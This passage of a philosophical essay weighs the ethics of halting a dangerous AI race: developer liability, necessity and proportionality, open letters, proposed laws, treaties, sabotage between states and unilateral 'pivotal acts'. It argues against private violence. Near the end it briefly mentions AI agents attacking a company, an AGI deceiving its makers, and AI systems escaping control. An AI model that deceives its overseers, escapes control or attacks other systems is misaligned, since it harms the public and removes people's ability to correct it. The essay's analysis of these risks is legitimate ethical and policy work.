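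C's defenders could avoid this problem by basing liability on fault. In her 2020 paper, Burri concludes that a person is plausibly liable because she is culpable for threatening unjustified harm, not merely responsible for it. In her 2021 paper, she looks favourably on accounts that tie liability to what the agent controls, such as whether she is doing wrong by her own lights. A man who fires a fifty-chamber revolver at a stranger controls whether he pulls the trigger but not which chamber comes up, so on this view he is probably liable even if the chamber is empty. A developer that knowingly takes an unjustified 2% risk would probably be liable too, even if its system turns out to be harmless. The disadvantage is that a developer that sincerely thinks its system is safe would escape liability, however foolish its reasons.

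On Jonathan Quong's moral status account, liability to defensive harm depends on whether a person treats others as if they lacked a right that they in fact have. Frowe's *Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* (2021) explains why Quong thinks the careful driver isn't liable. The risks of careful driving don't fall mainly on particular groups, its harms are side effects, and everyone benefits enough from driving to make the danger acceptable. The pedestrian therefore has no right that the driver stay at home. A's harms are side effects too, and extinction would kill rich and poor alike. But the farmer who can't afford the medicines gets nothing in return for her 2% risk, so A treats her as if she had no right against it, and on Quong's account A would probably be liable.

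Frowe objects that the benefits of a general practice can't justify one particular risk. A driver has to justify the risk of a trip by the prospective benefits of that trip, not by the benefits of driving in general. By the same reasoning, A can't defend a new model by pointing to what technology has done for humanity. Frowe thinks that whether the driver may impose the risk depends on whether she is willing to bear at least its foreseeable costs. The pedestrian can demand that she not leave those costs to him, though he can't demand that she stay at home. Neither A nor C could cover the costs of the disaster it risks, so Frowe's condition counts against both.

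This does not make everyone who works for A a legitimate target. Bazargan argues that the harm a person is liable to depends on how responsible she is. The careful driver might be liable to injury but not to death, even though her car is about to kill someone. Most of A's employees are much less responsible for the race than its chief executive, and the people who clean the data centres bear almost no responsibility. Bazargan also makes necessity a condition of liability, so if a painful pinch would stop the driver, she is liable to nothing worse. Likewise, if a statute would stop A, A is liable to the statute but not to sabotage.

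Burri's argument about fairness also favours the statute. She argues that even if we hold people responsible for their choices, we still have to decide which consequences to attach to which choices, and that holding people responsible is fair only if they know those consequences in advance. Governments have so far encouraged A, but a law forbidding the race would give A notice of what it stands to lose, which a surprise attack would not.

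### Who would pay for C's halt

Even if every account of liability counted against the developers, most of the cost of C's halt would fall on other people:

| Who loses | What they lose | Have they lost any protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and major shareholders of A and B | Profits and control of the technology | Probably, as far as is necessary to end the danger |
| Engineers at A and B | Their work, and perhaps their lives if C uses violence | Partly, but hardly ever to the point of death |
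| Patients waiting for the medicines | About 20 million lives over ten years | No |
| People killed in a war | 100 million lives, at a 1% chance | No |

This is the main gap in the strong conclusion. A person loses protection through her own conduct, and the patients and the war's victims have done nothing to lose theirs. They are also among the eight billion people whom A endangers, so C would be killing some of the people it set out to rescue.

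C can still argue that its halt is the lesser evil. Bazargan accepts that it can be permissible to harm people more than they are liable to be harmed when the alternative is much worse. But this justification is the same whether a company or a comet causes the danger, so A's guilt doesn't make it easier to meet. In the running example, the halt saves fewer than four expected lives for each one lost, a worse ratio than Foot's judge would achieve by framing an innocent man.

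Liability does make it easier to justify measures that burden the developers. If a government makes A pay for inspectors, refuses it permission to train a larger model or takes away the profits from a dangerous one, A has a weaker complaint than a company that endangers nobody would have. The strong conclusion is right about such measures, but its supporters usually want much more from it.

### Necessity, proportionality, success and authority

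Anyone who wants to use force has to meet four further conditions, which philosophers take mainly from the ethics of self-defence and war.

Necessity requires that no less harmful measure would work. Lawful remedies are still open, and the US government has already held models back. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks that year to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. C doesn't have to exhaust every remedy first, just as a neighbour doesn't have to wait for the fire brigade while a child is inside a burning house. But C would have to show that the danger is as immediate as the fire.

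Proportionality requires that the harm an action causes not be excessive compared with the harm it prevents. Philosophers divide it into a narrow test, for harm to people who are liable to be harmed, and a wide test, for harm to people who aren't. Cutting off A's electricity would probably pass the narrow test, but C's war has to pass the much stricter wide test.

The action must also have a reasonable prospect of success. Stopping A alone fails this test, since B would carry on. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic has made a similar point about its own position, saying that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who was in the lead. In its view, a credible slowdown needs several laboratories in several countries to stop on the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped.

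The last condition is authority. You don't need permission to fight off a strangler, because any harm falls on the two of you. When the harm falls on billions of other people, the decision should belong to somebody who answers to them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this objection to letting Amodei set the speed of AI development, since his company is winning the race. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the laboratories and national governments. The assembly would have a better claim to speak for the farmer than C has, though it would depend on governments to carry out its decisions.

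Private violence against AI companies or their staff fails all four conditions. Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of a halt, rejects it and supports force only when states use it to enforce a ban under law. He argues that an attack on one company wouldn't stop AI, so it has little prospect of success. It fails the other three conditions because lawful means are still open, the victims would mostly be employees with little responsibility or people who happened to be nearby, and no one has authorised the attacker to decide for everybody else. Appealing to liability doesn't justify the violence either, because on Bazargan's account a person is liable to defensive harm only if the harm helps to avert the threat. An engineer whose injury would prevent nothing is therefore not liable to it, whatever he has built.

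### Warnings and laws

Speech needs the least justification, because it exposes nobody to danger and leaves the decision with the people who hear it. Whistleblowing may involve breaking a promise to an employer, so a whistleblower ought to be accurate and leave dangerous technical details out of the warning. But a promise to keep a company's secrets can hardly oblige anyone to hide a threat to everyone's life.

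In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a very mild warning, the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The 1,224 signatories wrote that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Almost 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, including Amodei, but only about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's.

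Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter decent but much too soft. He said experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger but thought fewer people would have signed a stronger one. That seems a reasonable compromise for a petition, though a government that read only the letter might not realise how frightened some signatories were. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) repeats the charge that such warnings are marketing. Even if he is right about the motive, reliable tools for checking that rivals have slowed down would still be useful, because they would make it harder to claim that only force can work.

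Legislation needs more justification because it binds people who disagree. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed principles for a law that would stop well short of a halt. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally. He also wants mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside every frontier company, a limit on the industry's overall pace, and a waiting period before a much stronger model may be used to help build its successor. The government could block releases and training through a defined process meant to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions. Amodei wants all this to be compulsory because he thinks a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

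These proposals do well on the four conditions. Developers bear most of the costs, courts and voters can review the decisions, and the old patient would lose months rather than ten years. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports an objection from David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, that giant companies can afford such rules and small ones can't. A small firm that adapts a modest model for its customers hasn't endangered the world, so in terms of liability it has a fair complaint if the law treats it like A. That is a reason to write the law around the most dangerous systems, though safety advocates answer that small models anyone can download and modify carry risks of their own.

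Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues against a halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, since he thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build it. This is a fair criticism of the running example, which gives A's system a 2% risk however A behaves. If slower, more careful building could halve the risk just as a ten-year halt could, the halt would fail the test of necessity. But Amodei's argument assumes that developers will be able to tell when they have been careful enough, and Pachocki's warning gives some reason to doubt this. About a week later, Amodei backed a global pause on the condition that China took part, according to Digital Journal's *Anthropic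 boss backs global AI pause if China included* (2026). That position is much closer to the view of people who want to stop.

In his September essay, Amodei adds that any delay helps only if somebody has a use for the time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

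Congress hadn't acted on any of this by early December. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay without a new law or any real enforcement. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton quotes one scholar who expects Trump to veto whatever they pass and another who thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. So it is too early for C to say that legislation has failed.

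### Treaties

The usual reason for wanting a treaty is that a national law can't bind a developer abroad. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. Governments would move the most powerful AI chips to places that international inspectors could monitor, forbid private owners to keep more than a handful unmonitored, and ban research into making AI more powerful. As in Yudkowsky's 2023 article, the last resort against a state that refused would be to destroy its data centre.

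Other proposals come closer to asking for consent. A 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement had more than 50,000 signatories by the time AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027 that keeps AI working for humanity's benefit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

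Sceptics doubt that states would keep such promises, but *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather that both held back and races only because it expects the other to. Reporters often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to keep a promise to stop. The paper starts from the racers' own premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If a system could defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would be a catastrophe for the country that built it, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and whoever commanded the system would have enough power to end democracy at home. A government that believes the premise should therefore prefer mutual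 restraint, provided it can check that the other side is complying.

They think checking is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That difference seems doubtful in 2026, when the companies sell earlier versions of the models they are racing to improve. Inspectors would have to look inside ordinary commercial data centres, and firms and armies will resist that.

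Enforcing a treaty against a state that never signed it needs more justification than enforcing a statute. That state's government may be liable if it builds a system that threatens everyone, but its citizens are not, and neither are people elsewhere who would die if it retaliated. The members' broad agreement gives them better authority than C has, but it doesn't reduce the harm a war would cause.

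### Sabotage between states

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The idea was that no state would bid for AI dominance, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project and, if necessary, attack its data centres. They presented the system partly as a description of how the great powers would behave anyway, and recommended making it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and telling rivals in advance what would provoke a response.

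Critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, doubted that threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects would work like nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas outsiders may not know how close a rival's laboratory is to superintelligence, and sabotage might only delay the work. The scheme also depends on striking first, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Katzke and Futerman had described much the same behaviour three months earlier, as a reason not to race at all. They pointed out that a state might risk a limited attack, believing that the war would stay limited.

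Threatening to damage machinery is less serious than threatening to kill people, and a threat that works kills nobody. But the threat deters only if the state is ready to carry it out, so the state has to justify the attack as well as the threat. It would meet few of the conditions for doing so. It might not know whether the danger was close enough to make force necessary, and at most its own citizens would have authorised the attack. The scheme also aims to stop one state from becoming dominant, which isn't quite the same as protecting the public, because two rivals could develop dangerous systems at the same pace without provoking each other.

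A state that threatens other racers while racing itself can be accused of hypocrisy. In an example from Burri's 2021 paper, a man planting vegetables may defend himself against a passer-by who attacks him for no reason, even if the gardener has done terrible things in the past, because liability depends on the present threat and not on who is the better person overall. By the same reasoning, a racing state's past wrongs wouldn't protect its rival from sabotage. But the state's own racing is also a present threat, so if it may sabotage its rival, the rival may sabotage it.

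### Acting alone

A pivotal act is the hardest to justify, because one actor would choose to take a risk on everyone's behalf and answer to no one. Critch objects that even planning one makes the race worse. A laboratory that intends to shut down its rivals by force must hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Its staff will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders, and harder to trust one another as their numbers grow. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them. Rivals will hear of the plan from former staff and, fearing for their property and perhaps their lives, will cut corners to win.

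Critch also worries that the AGI carrying out the plan might be deceiving its makers. He still thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down an AI system that has escaped control, as long as AGI developers aren't the ones who plan to use them. A laboratory's role would be to show outsiders what its systems can do, so that they see the need for restraint.

There are three serious replies. Yudkowsky's is that rivals would catch up before outsiders could act. Another is that the companies are already racing, for money and out of fear of China, so secret plans for a pivotal act may add little to the race. The third, a compromise suggested by a reader of Critch's post, is that unlimited technical ability would remove the need for political support, and vice versa, but any realistic plan will need a good deal of both.

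The events of 2026 gave each side some evidence. Amodei, Altman and others publicly asked for limits after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Critch had hoped evidence would persuade people in much this way, but by December the only result was a voluntary accord. Critch's argument against planning for one laboratory to stop all its rivals still seems stronger than the replies. They show at most that cooperation might fail, not that a laboratory could carry out such a plan without provoking the kind of emergency it wanted to prevent.

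Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a more general danger, which they called the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning actors can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it. The action therefore happens more often than it should, even if the actors' judgments are right on average.

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their system is safe enough to launch. The chance that at least one of them launches a system it shouldn't is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and one such launch is enough for a catastrophe. If ten states each have the same independent chance of wrongly concluding that only force can stop the race, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is also about 65%, and one is enough for a war.

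The three philosophers propose that each actor give weight to the others' judgment, for instance by going ahead only if most of the group would. A group made up only of developers might share the same mistakes, so the people they endanger would need a say as well. Requiring everyone's agreement would bring the curse back in another form, because if any state could block a halt in a treaty negotiation, the state that most underestimated the danger would decide for all the others.
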